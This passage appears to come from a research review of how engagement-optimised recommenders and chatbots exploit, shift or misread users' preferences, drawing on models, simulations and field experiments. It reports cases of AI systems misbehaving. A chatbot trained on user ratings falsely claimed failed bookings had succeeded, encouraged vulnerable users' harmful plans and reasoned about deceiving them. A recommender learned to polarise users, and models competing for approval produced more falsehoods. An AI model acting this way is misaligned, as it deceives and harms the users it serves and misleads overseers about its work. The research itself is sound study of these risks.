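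Bob's case also shows why it is hard to say what the system should do instead. Before his conversion, he would want it never to show him conspiracy content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, but afterwards he would want it always to show him such content. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a case where the influence seems welcome, which complicates any wish we might have to side with the original Bob. For example, Ruth's item B could be a lecture course that is dull at first and absorbing once she understands the basics, with exactly the same minutes.

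It isn't always right to side with the earlier self, either. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If it keeps maximising those preferences, it may encourage the patterns even though he would otherwise have come to question them. Ashton and Franklin (2022) conclude in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that causal analysis alone can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, so he would welcome a recommender that gave him a taste for them.

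### Selection without foresight

A company might decide to train only myopic systems. Suppose its current ranking model correctly predicts that Ruth will watch A for 10 minutes and B for 6, so it shows her A. An engineer then changes how the model handles missing data, which accidentally makes the new version overestimate how long people like Ruth will watch B and show them B instead. The new version is worse at predicting the next response.

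The company runs a 30-day A/B test. Among users like Ruth, the new version gets fewer minutes than the old one on the first day and matches it on the second. By the end, the new version has totaled 412 minutes per user, compared with 300 for the old one, and the company launches it. Nobody knows why it did better, and the engineers may well believe they have fixed something.

A two-week test would have had the same result, with 188 minutes against 140. A longer test catches features that people tire of, such as Facebook's extra notifications, but it doesn't help here because B's lead keeps growing.

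After the launch, the company retrains its model on records of users who are now hooked. The model correctly predicts 14 minutes for B and 10 for A. Even if someone fixed the original mistake, a perfectly accurate myopic system would keep showing Ruth item B. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that influence what they predict, says that engineers mainly deal with the resulting changes in data by retraining. Retraining makes the model accurate about Ruth as she is now, but it doesn't undo the change in her.

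Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, distinguish learning from steering. A platform learns when it adapts its choices to people as they are, and it steers when it moves them towards behaviour that suits it better. They write the distinction as an identity about prediction error:

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

Here φ is the platform's previous model, θ is the new one, and R(φ, θ) is the new model's error on people whose behaviour the previous model has shaped. PR(θ) is the new model's error once people have responded to it. The first term on the right measures learning and the bracket steering.

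Hardt and colleagues say that the distinction applies to other objectives too. For Ruth's daily minutes, once she is hooked, it looks like this:

14 = 6 + (14 − 6)

Of the 14 minutes item B earns, 6 come from the user as the old version left her and 8 come from changing her. An engineer who evaluated the new version on old records would see only 6 minutes for B against 10 for A, and would reject it. An A/B test measures all 14, so Hardt and colleagues list A/B testing among the ways a firm can steer people. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), machine learning had previously studied only learning, meaning optimizing for people as they already are.

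Repeated retraining can do harm even when nobody selects for engagement. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) models a group of people deciding whether to cooperate to avoid a shared loss, where forecasts of their behaviour influence what they do. Repeatedly retraining the forecaster for accuracy minimised the group's welfare from a large share of starting points. A forecast that nobody will cooperate can be perfectly accurate because it discourages everyone from cooperating.

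Some evidence from a real platform also suggests that retraining can have lasting effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment with a temporary campaign intended to do social good. The recommender learned from the behaviour that the campaign prompted, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. This supports the claim that a recommender can turn a temporary change in behaviour into a lasting one. It doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed, because the campaign may have revealed tastes that users already had, as the paper acknowledges.

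However, the outer loop searches crudely, because it can only choose among versions that engineers happen to build. It is likely to find simple effects, such as showing more of B, but much less likely to find a plan with many steps, each worthless without the others. A long-horizon system could in principle find such a plan.

### More engagement with the same preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that engagement can diverge from welfare even when a feed doesn't change what people want, as it did in Ruth's case. They compare a platform to a host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, though the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

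Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive side, "system 1", and a reflective side, "system 2". They treat the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones. After each item, the impulsive side may carry on to the next. If it doesn't, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account that it may not be able to leave when it wants to.

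Four numbers describe the situation:

- p, or moreishness, is the probability that an item triggers the impulsive side to carry on.
- q, or span, is the probability after each item that the reflective side still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item while the reflective side still wants more.
- W is what she could have got from doing something else in the time one item takes.

A session has two phases. In the first, she gains v − W per item on average, and the phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items. In the second, the reflective side has had enough, but the impulsive side keeps going for an average of p/(1 − p) more items, each of which costs her W. So if she opens the app, the expected length of a session and its expected value to her are:

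length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value is negative, she stays away. Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the platform makes its content more moreish but changes nothing else.

| Moreishness p | Items watched per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

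Engagement nearly triples while the user's welfare falls by nine tenths, though her preferences are the same in every row. This can happen even if the platform wants only to make her happy, because in the model it sees session lengths and reasonably takes longer sessions as a sign that people like what they get. After a long run of apparent improvements, she deletes the app, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that in this case the moreishness that maximises engagement leaves the user with exactly zero value.

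The platform could also have reached nine items by raising the span to 8/9 and leaving moreishness at zero. The session would then have been worth 18 to her instead of 6. Session length alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Moreishness can also benefit users. Suppose more moreish content is more valuable, so that v = 3 + p. With the other numbers unchanged, engagement and the user's welfare rise together until p is about 0.55, where she is best off. Beyond that, her welfare falls while engagement keeps rising, until it peaks when p is about 0.94 and the session is again worth nothing to her.

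Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that is best for the user, it must either be more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value per item. The second can happen even if the user has no impulsive side. For example, a series of instructional videos may keep someone watching because it takes ten videos to explain what one could. But if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is close to the best a platform can do for its users.

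The zero at the peak depends on the optimistic assumption that the reflective side correctly predicts how long the impulsive side will keep the user on the app. Someone who thinks her app's moreishness is 0.8 when it is really 0.95 would keep opening it and end up worse off each time, so the harm could be greater than the model implies.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) also keeps preferences fixed, but lets the user's reflective side choose a pattern of engagement to influence what the algorithm shows her. For example, she might skip a video she would enjoy now so that she sees fewer like it. Whether she leads the algorithm or follows it depends on how far ahead she looks. The model assumes that users know how rewarding the content will be and that the platform observes their strategies. Real users know much less, and may not want to plan their viewing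 strategically.

### Exploiting, shifting and misreading

The models so far describe two ways a feed can become one that people would reject on reflection. It can exploit a weakness a user already has, as moreish content does, or it can change what she wants, as item B does to Ruth. A feed can also go wrong simply because the platform is mistaken about what its users want.

*Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) studies misreading in a recommender that is designed only to give users what they like but sees only noisy signals of their tastes. Suppose that 10 of 100 users want jazz and 90 want pop, and that the signals point to the right taste 80% of the time for both groups. The signals then point to jazz for 26 users, of whom 8 want jazz and 18 want pop. Pop is the better guess even for these 26, so the recommender plays everyone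 pop.

Haupt proves that if the noise is symmetric in this way, the share of minority content cannot exceed the minority's share of users. With asymmetric noise, the content share can be anything from zero to twice the user share, so measurement error doesn't always hurt minorities. For example, if all 10 jazz lovers and 10 of the pop lovers sent the jazz signal, the recommender could play jazz to all 20 and be right half the time.

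Optimising for engagement tends to correct misreading, because better data would let Haupt's recommender serve jazz lovers and would also raise engagement. But better data would make exploitation worse, because a more accurate model finds temptations like the crisps faster. It would also make preference shifting worse if the system or the company's tests reward such shifts.

The three routes can be hard to tell apart from behaviour. Ashton and Franklin observe that it is difficult to know whether a system has learned about its users, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to act in ways that suit its objective. Restoring the old feed and asking people about it might help. A user whose weakness the new feed exploited should return to her old habits and be relieved. A user whose preferences it shifted may miss the new feed and look for item B elsewhere. A user whom the system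 had only misread should like the old feed better and may even watch more. Real people will often fit more than one of these descriptions, and habits take time to fade.

### Whether engagement rewards predictability

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the best-known argument that recommenders change people. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he says that the way to maximise clicks is to change users' preferences "so that they become more predictable", not simply to show them items they like to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that click-maximising algorithms will learn to manipulate people in this way, and that this may be contributing to polarisation.

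But clicks and predictability are different. Someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable and worthless to the platform. Suppose a user clicks on one post in a hundred, at random. If you always predict that she won't click, you will be right 99% of the time. If the platform gets her to click on five posts in a hundred, the same prediction is right only 95% of the time. She is now five times as engaged but less predictable. Any rise in her click rate that leaves it below one half makes her less predictable. Ruth was perfectly predictable before and after she got hooked, and item B won because 14 is more than 10.

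A recommender gains clicks by making a user more predictable when it is losing clicks because it doesn't know what she wants. Suppose a user wants politics on half of all days and cooking on the other half, and the system can't tell which she wants on a given day. She clicks on a post that fits her mood with probability 0.9 and on one that doesn't with probability 0.1, so the system can expect 0.5 clicks per post whichever topic it shows. If it could make her want politics every day, it could show her only politics and expect 0.9. Everitt and colleagues similarly suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender could gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

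Even here, the system could earn the same 0.9 by detecting her mood more accurately, so changing her is worthwhile only if it is easier.

Russell's claim is strongest where accurate prediction is itself the objective. Hardt and colleagues show that a firm that optimises accuracy after people have responded to its model can do at least as well as one that only fits past data, because it can steer people towards more predictable behaviour. A platform could also steer creators, by rewarding them for making consistent videos so that their audiences become easier to forecast. But predictions can be accurate in one sense without users becoming more predictable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictions that match the frequency of outcomes perfectly while explaining none of the variation between people. This happens, for example, if half of all users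 click and the model gives everyone a 50% chance of clicking.

The evidence is mixed on whether recommendations make users more predictable. In a simulation by Chaney and colleagues, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), repeated retraining made users' behaviour more alike than their preferences warranted, although those preferences never changed. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) measured similarity differently and found the opposite for some of the same kinds of algorithm. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a field experiment on Spotify in which personalised recommendations increased engagement and narrowed what each person listened to, while making users less like one another. Narrower listening is probably easier to predict, but engagement may have risen because listeners were getting more of what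 they already liked, rather than because they had become predictable.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum asks whether there is evidence that recommender systems are changing people's preferences. It accepts Russell's argument in principle but doubts that the argument describes present systems, because making people more predictable is hard. Any gain from doing so would presumably be lost in the noise, and would be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like.

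The point about noise is convincing for a system that tries to learn how to change one particular person, but weaker for the outer loop, which averages over many people. Suppose a new version of a feed adds 0.1 minutes to daily viewing time, which has a standard deviation of 30 minutes across users. By the usual statistical formula, a test with about 1.4 million users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Meta's test of its survey-based model involved more people than that.

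The comparison with existing tastes gives good reason to expect that most of a recommender's success comes from matching posts to what users already like. But a company can keep both kinds of improvement, so its recommender may also gain from changing users. The comparison also makes Russell's political example hard to test, because extreme posts may draw clicks immediately, and a myopic system might therefore show many of them even if they never changed anyone.

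An engagement objective rewards moving people into whatever state yields more engagement. That state is only sometimes a more predictable one, so Russell's argument doesn't really depend on users becoming more predictable.

### Why an incentive may go unpursued

A system with too little data or training may never act on its incentive to change people. In their paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues also mention low capacity and convergence to a local optimum as obstacles. A local optimum is a strategy that no small change improves, though a very different strategy would be better. For example, if a system has learned that Ruth watches A for 10 minutes and B for 6, it may stop showing her B and never learn that B would have led to a 14-minute session the next day. Even if it occasionally tries B, it must work out that the short session caused the long one the next day, rather than the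 weather or a quiet day at work.

Companies use training methods that take future rewards into account. A contributor to the forum discussion points out that Facebook has experimented with deep reinforcement learning for notifications, though it is unclear from the published account how much planning this involved. Krueger and colleagues, and Evans and Kasirzadeh, have tested whether trained systems find strategies that change simulated users.

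A system also needs power over its users. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by any action open to it:

P = sup_f (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here N is the number of users, z(u) is user u's current behaviour, z_f(u) is that behaviour if the firm takes action f, "dist" measures the difference between them, and "sup" picks out the most influential action. They prove that if small changes in behaviour have only small effects on the firm's objective, the firm's power limits how much it can gain from steering users. A firm with little power therefore can't do much better than fit its model to people as they are.

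In the paper's theoretical model, a monopoly that personalises its decisions has the most power, and competition reduces that power. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, it can fall to zero. But social media apps are poor substitutes for one another if your friends are on only one of them, and getting hooked on one app may also make a competitor's app less of a substitute. If the feud that Ruth follows appears on only one app, showing it to her gives that app more power over her.

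Users can also limit the effect. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who know that what they watch influences their opinions. It compares users who always consume the same share of what the system recommends with users who cut back over time, either on a fixed schedule or in response to how far their opinions have drifted. Cutting back can prevent or limit unwanted shifts while still letting people get some enjoyment from the platform.

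This protects only people who notice the drift. Nora, who thinks she is just passing the time, would have no reason to cut back. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) presents a related model of feeds that use people's social networks, and finds that the platform prefers passive users because it gains from consumption. If so, a version of the feed that happened to make people less watchful would tend to win its A/B test, and the company would launch it for the same reason it launched item B.

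## Simulations of recommenders trained on artificial users

An incentive to change users does harm only if the recommender learns to act on it. Researchers can look for this by training a recommender on artificial users, which are programs that respond to items according to rules. No real person is at risk, and the researchers can read the users' tastes directly, which no platform can do. But the researchers also write the rules for how those tastes change, so a result may come more from the rules than from anything the recommender learned.

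### Changing the training without changing the objective

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a system built to be myopic stays myopic. They call an incentive "hidden" from a system if the system wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited data and capacity, and "revealed" if it would. A myopic recommender should never learn that the item it shows today affects the user's tastes tomorrow, so the incentive to change those tastes, though it exists, should stay hidden from it.

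They tested this with a simple game. In each round, a program either cooperates or defects. Defecting earns it half a point more in that round but a whole point less in the next. Cooperating is like showing Ruth item B, which earned less on the first day and more afterwards. The program's training counted only the current round's points, so it should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

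Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many programs side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The points for each move stayed the same. In large populations with frequent copying, the programs often learned to cooperate. A program that has been cooperating starts each round with an advantage, so it tends to score well and get copied, even though its own training doesn't reward it for looking ahead.

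Even without copying, a myopic objective didn't guarantee myopic behaviour. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action brings in each situation. In 10 of 30 runs, it settled into mostly cooperating, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. This happened only when they started the algorithm with a particular invented memory, so the result is weaker than the one with copying.

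They also simulated a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which type of article a user will click on, and its prediction decides which article goes at the top. Two rules govern the users:

- Seeing an article at the top always increases that user type's interest in its topic.
- A user type's loyalty to the service goes up or down according to its interest in the top article, so poorly served types make up less and less of the audience.

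Krueger and colleagues trained recommenders to make accurate predictions, 20 at a time, with and without copying, and repeated this 20 times. With copying, accuracy rose faster, and the audience and its interests changed faster. The interests also changed more overall. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy and found that those trained with copying changed users more when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. So among the more accurate recommenders, accuracy alone doesn't seem to explain the larger changes in users. The copying seems to have favoured recommenders that made users easier to predict, as well as those that predicted them well.

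The researchers stress that they built user change into the simulation. They found that the training procedure affects how much users change. This result also depends on the audience's make-up changing faster than individual interests do. Because the objective was accuracy, the result supports Russell's argument about predictability where that argument was already strongest, and provides little evidence about systems that maximise clicks.

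The copying step does roughly what a company does in the outer loop when it keeps the version with the best test results. But every ten steps it copies everything a recommender has learned, while a company compares a few versions over weeks, so the simulation applies far more selection than A/B testing.

### Polarising users to get clicks later

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied a long-horizon recommender in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They define "user tampering" as a recommender changing a user's opinions as part of a strategy to get more engagement later.

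Their definition separates what a system could learn from what it has learned. User tampering is learnable if the system has an incentive to change the user's opinions. To decide whether a system exploits it, they imagine training the same system in a world where recommendations have no effect on what users want later. If the system trained in that world would make a different recommendation in at least one situation, the real one is exploiting user tampering. This comes close to Pepp and colleagues' condition for manipulation, that an influence occurs partly because it tends to have that effect. Researchers could run this comparison directly only in a simulation, since nobody can switch off the effect of posts on real people.

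In the simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns one point per click, and later clicks count almost as much as earlier ones. Its only inputs are the number of posts it has shown from each source and the number the user clicked on. One of the five simulated users, the "strong left" user, initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. When a left-wing or right-wing user sees a post from the opposing side, she becomes more likely to click on posts from her own side, up to a 75% chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research by Bail and colleagues suggesting that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

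Under that rule, polarising a user can increase total clicks. Suppose that each right-wing post she sees makes the strong left user 10% more likely to click on left-wing posts (an invented figure), so her chance of clicking on one rises from 40% to 44%, then 48.4%, and so on. If the recommender shows her only left-wing posts, the expected total is 12 clicks from 30 posts. If it shows her seven right-wing posts first, the expected number of clicks from those is only 0.7, but they raise her chance of clicking on a left-wing post to the 75% limit. The remaining 23 left-wing posts then add an expected 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18.

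The recommender, trained with Q-learning, found a strategy of this kind. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing posts to identify what she liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed her right-wing posts, which she rarely clicked on, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on users who weren't in its training. Under the rule, opposing posts don't polarise the centrist user, and the recommender mostly showed that user the kinds of posts they already liked.

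The study gave the recommender no information that users could become polarised, and no reward for polarising them. It inspired Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), but Sparr deliberately designed rewards to encourage the manipulation of simulated users, to show how someone might use a recommender for that purpose.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared their recommender with a crude alternative, which chooses sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticks to whichever has had the best click rate. It got a similar number of clicks, which they find worrying because training kept producing the tampering strategy even though one without tampering did about as well. But the result also suggests that, in this simulation, a platform would lose few clicks by giving up tampering. The comparison is imperfect because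 some of the ten random posts come from the opposing side, so the crude recommender polarises users a little by accident.

The study has five simulated users, three sources and a version of Q-learning that provably finds the best strategy given enough experience. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose that version because they wanted to know the best strategy. A commercial system would use neural networks, which come with no such guarantee, and would have far more posts to choose from. The researchers call for tests with neural networks and more realistic users. Telling natural changes in preference from induced ones is hard, but they see some progress in the work of Carroll and colleagues, who proposed penalising recommenders for shifting preferences.

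### Harm without any strategy

A recommender can narrow what users see, or what they want, without finding any strategy that depends on changing them. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, by Chaney and colleagues, showed this by simulating 100 users whose preferences never change. Each user knows about 98% of an item's value to her before choosing. In every round, ten new items arrive and each user picks one item she hasn't picked before, weighing how much she expects to like it against how far down the list it is.

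The simulation compares four ordinary recommenders with a random one and an ideal one that is given every item's true value. The ordinary recommenders use methods such as ranking items by popularity or learning from similar users' choices, and none of them plans ahead. One version of the experiment trains them once, halfway through 100 rounds. The other retrains them in every round after the tenth, on data that their own recommendations have shaped.

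To measure how alike two users' behaviour is, the researchers divide the number of items both have chosen by the number that at least one has chosen. If each has chosen ten items and they share five, the result is 5/15, or one third. They then compare this with the same pair's result under the ideal recommender. When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the effect faded. With repeated retraining, it kept growing for all four ordinary recommenders, without a matching gain in the value users got. Users who got less value also tended to be those whose behaviour had moved closest to their neighbours'.

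The recommender infers these users' preferences incorrectly because some of their choices reflect only what it put at the top of the list, and this leaves them worse off. This isn't manipulation unless people's habit of choosing from the top of a list counts as a weakness.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let preferences change. Their single artificial user has a number for each of 100 items that represents her interest in it, and starts somewhere between −1 and 1. The recommender shows her five items at a time. The higher her interest in an item, the likelier she is to click on it: the probability is 50% at an interest of 0, about 73% at 1 and over 99% at 5. For a typical item, a click raises her interest by a small fixed amount and a failure to click lowers it by the same amount. (For some items the rule works in reverse.)

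This rule amplifies small differences. Suppose her interest in an item starts at 1 and each response moves it by 0.01. She clicks 73% of the time, so her interest rises by about 0.005 on average each time she sees the item. As her interest rises, she clicks more often, which makes it rise faster. If her interest starts at −1, it falls on average, and the fall speeds up in the same way.

The simulation ran for 5,000 steps with each of five recommenders. One had exact data on the user's interests and always showed her the five items she currently liked best. Two others used standard methods to learn her interests from clicks, and a fourth picked items at random. With the first three, the items she saw and her strongest interests both soon narrowed to five. None of these three was designed to change her, and showing people what they like best seems helpful.

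The fifth recommender picks the items that will increase the simulated user's interest fastest, whether or not she likes them now. Of the five, it changed her interests the most quickly and maximised her clicks over the long run. Jiang and colleagues built in the knowledge of which items would have this effect, so the simulation doesn't show that a recommender would learn this by itself. A myopic recommender was already enough to narrow her interests, and foresight only made this happen faster.

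Even with random recommendations, the simulated user's interests slowly drifted to extremes. So if a person's interests narrow while she uses a real platform's feed, the feed's ranking may have had little effect, and researchers could measure that effect only by comparing the feed with another one.

The drift follows almost directly from the rule, and the researchers prove the same for a wide class of similar rules. Real people also get bored with what they see too often, and the model treats interest in each item as independent of interest in every other. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) argues that this assumption is inconsistent with recommenders that learn from similar users, which rely on connections between users and between items.

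### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Two studies of language models test the same mechanism, in which training on people's responses rewards whatever produces the response. Unlike a recommender, which chooses among existing items, a language model writes text, so it can produce a manipulative message that no creator made.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. After each batch of conversations, training made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely. The updated chatbot then held the next batch of conversations.

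In one setting, the user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see this and tends to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot mentions an error. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users describe a temptation, such as drug use or violence, and approve of replies that support it. The chatbot learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

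Since not everyone rewards encouragement to take drugs, the researchers repeated the second test with two groups of users, one that rewarded encouragement and one that rewarded sensible advice. The background notes on the first group suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the notes didn't call anyone gullible, as long as something in them distinguished the two groups.

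Something similar might happen to Nora, whose feed exploits her loneliness but does her neighbour little harm. Averages can hide such harm. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same on public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) as it had before training.

Williams and colleagues had a chatbot trained in this way write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though it sometimes also said it was willing to deceive the user for his own good. An investigator looking for evidence of intent in that reasoning would mostly have found kindness. The researchers warn that such written reasoning may not reflect what produces the reply.

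The chatbot exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had, within one or two turns of conversation. The researchers also tried training it over as many as ten turns, which gave it more room to change users gradually. This longer training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with the shorter conversations. This is modest evidence that, with 2024 methods, chatbots learned to exploit users' existing weaknesses more easily than to change users gradually.

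In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for the approval of a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who commented on both versions and chose the one they preferred. Training made the model more likely to produce text like the preferred version. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

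The trained models then competed against their untrained selves on new material, and another language model checked their messages for falsehoods. These are the results for the variant that learned from comments:

| Task | Model | Contests won | False or misleading before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
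| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six rows. El and Zou say that such behaviour emerges even when the models are explicitly told to stay truthful. In the last row, however, Llama won more of the audience while making fewer false claims. Competing for attention therefore doesn't always favour dishonesty, and whether it does may depend on how the model behaved before training.

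The increases sound larger in the paper's abstract. It reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is an increase from fewer than two false posts in a hundred to fewer than five. For sales, the abstract combines results from two training runs, a 6.3% gain from Llama trained without the comments and a 14.0% rise in deception from Llama trained with them. For elections, it combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

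El and Zou also asked real people to compare sales pitches from the trained and untrained Llama, a check that is rare in this field. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. Training on a simulated audience can therefore make a model's sales pitches more appealing to real people. Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches contained a misrepresentation, so most of its advantage must have come from something other than deception.

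### What artificial users can and cannot establish

Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to simulate the users of recommenders. Each simulated user reads a description of an item and decides whether to choose it, so researchers no longer have to represent users as a few click probabilities. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) identifies RecAgent as the earliest such system and Agent4Rec as a later one designed to imitate real behaviour. It considers them limited in how deeply they simulate filter bubbles, in which a recommender keeps narrowing what someone sees.

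Researchers have to tell artificial users how to behave. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) simulates users who choose items over repeated rounds, and its prompt tells them to decide in line with their persona and their previous choices. Following a persona makes a user harder to change, while following previous choices may keep her choosing whatever the recommender happened to show her first. Either way, the instruction affects what the simulation is meant to measure. According to *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026), researchers mostly write such prompts by intuition, and the prompts fail when used for a different kind of item.

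A simulation's settings can determine whether a recommender appears to have any effect. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) compares a chronological feed with two recommenders in a simulated social network, and counts users' actions as engagement. The results changed with the number of actions each user could take, the prompts, and the size of the language model playing the users, so a researcher might have concluded either that recommenders increase engagement or that they make no difference.

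These weaknesses become more serious when simulated users help train a recommender, not just test it. *SimRec* (2026) lists several recent projects that train conversational recommenders this way. *Thought-Augmented Planning for LLM-Powered Interactive Recommender Agent* (2025), which uses simulated users for testing, acknowledges that they still differ from real ones. A recommender trained on simulated users could learn to exploit quirks of the language model that simulates them. Some of those quirks might be human weaknesses that the model learned from human writing, while others might not exist in real people.

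Simulations are good evidence about training, however. Krueger and colleagues gave both of their training procedures the same users and the same objective, so users must have changed more under one because of the procedure itself. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender found a three-stage strategy that nobody had described to it. Together with the chatbot studies, these results show that a system can exploit or change people without anyone asking it to. Ordinary training can be enough if users respond in the right way and the system gets enough experience.

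These studies assume that real users respond to posts as the simulated users do. In the earlier example with the strong left user, each opposing post made her 10% more likely to click on posts from her own side, and polarising her raised the expected total from 12 clicks to about 18. Showing her an opposing post loses 0.3 expected clicks, because she would have been more likely to click on a left-wing one. If it made her only 2% more likely to click on each of the 29 posts that follow, the recommender would gain about 0.23 clicks, which is less than it lost. The strategy raises total clicks only if the effect is more than about 2.6%. If opposing posts made people more moderate, the recommender would gain nothing by showing them to her. We couldn't find out which of these responses is true of real people by running the simulation longer or with a better algorithm.

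## Experiments on people who use ranked feeds

Experiments can show how real people respond to a feed. Companies routinely run them as A/B tests, but mostly to measure engagement. Outside researchers have used experiments to test whether people want what a feed shows them, whether they use it more than they would like, and whether it changes their opinions.

### Whether people want what engagement ranking selects

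Many studies have found that emotional posts get more engagement. That doesn't show that ranking exploits anyone, because people may choose to follow emotional accounts, or may be glad to see emotional posts from accounts they follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by asking people about individual tweets (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

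In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for them, covering the screen so that they couldn't read the tweets yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. For each of these tweets, shown in random order, participants then said what emotions the author seemed to express, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. This was an audit and not a randomised trial, since each person judged both feeds.

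The table gives the difference between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread).

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.47 means that a random score from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 63% of the time. With a difference of 0.06, this happens about 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the groups didn't differ.

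People liked the engagement-based selection very slightly better overall, but liked its political tweets less. Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking doesn't cater to stated preferences. That is fair for politics but a little strong for the whole feed, which did no worse than the chronological one. Their better evidence is that the ranking barely raised approval, even though Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed.

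The engagement-based feed also contained more partisan tweets and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 standard deviations each). Its tweets made readers feel worse about the other side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). Because readers' politics may affect how they judge a tweet's tone, the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 rate the tweets and got similar results.

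The researchers expected the engagement-based feed to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies keep the versions that bring people back, and good feelings should do that. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Even after years of A/B testing, a feed can evidently make people angrier than a plain list of recent tweets would.

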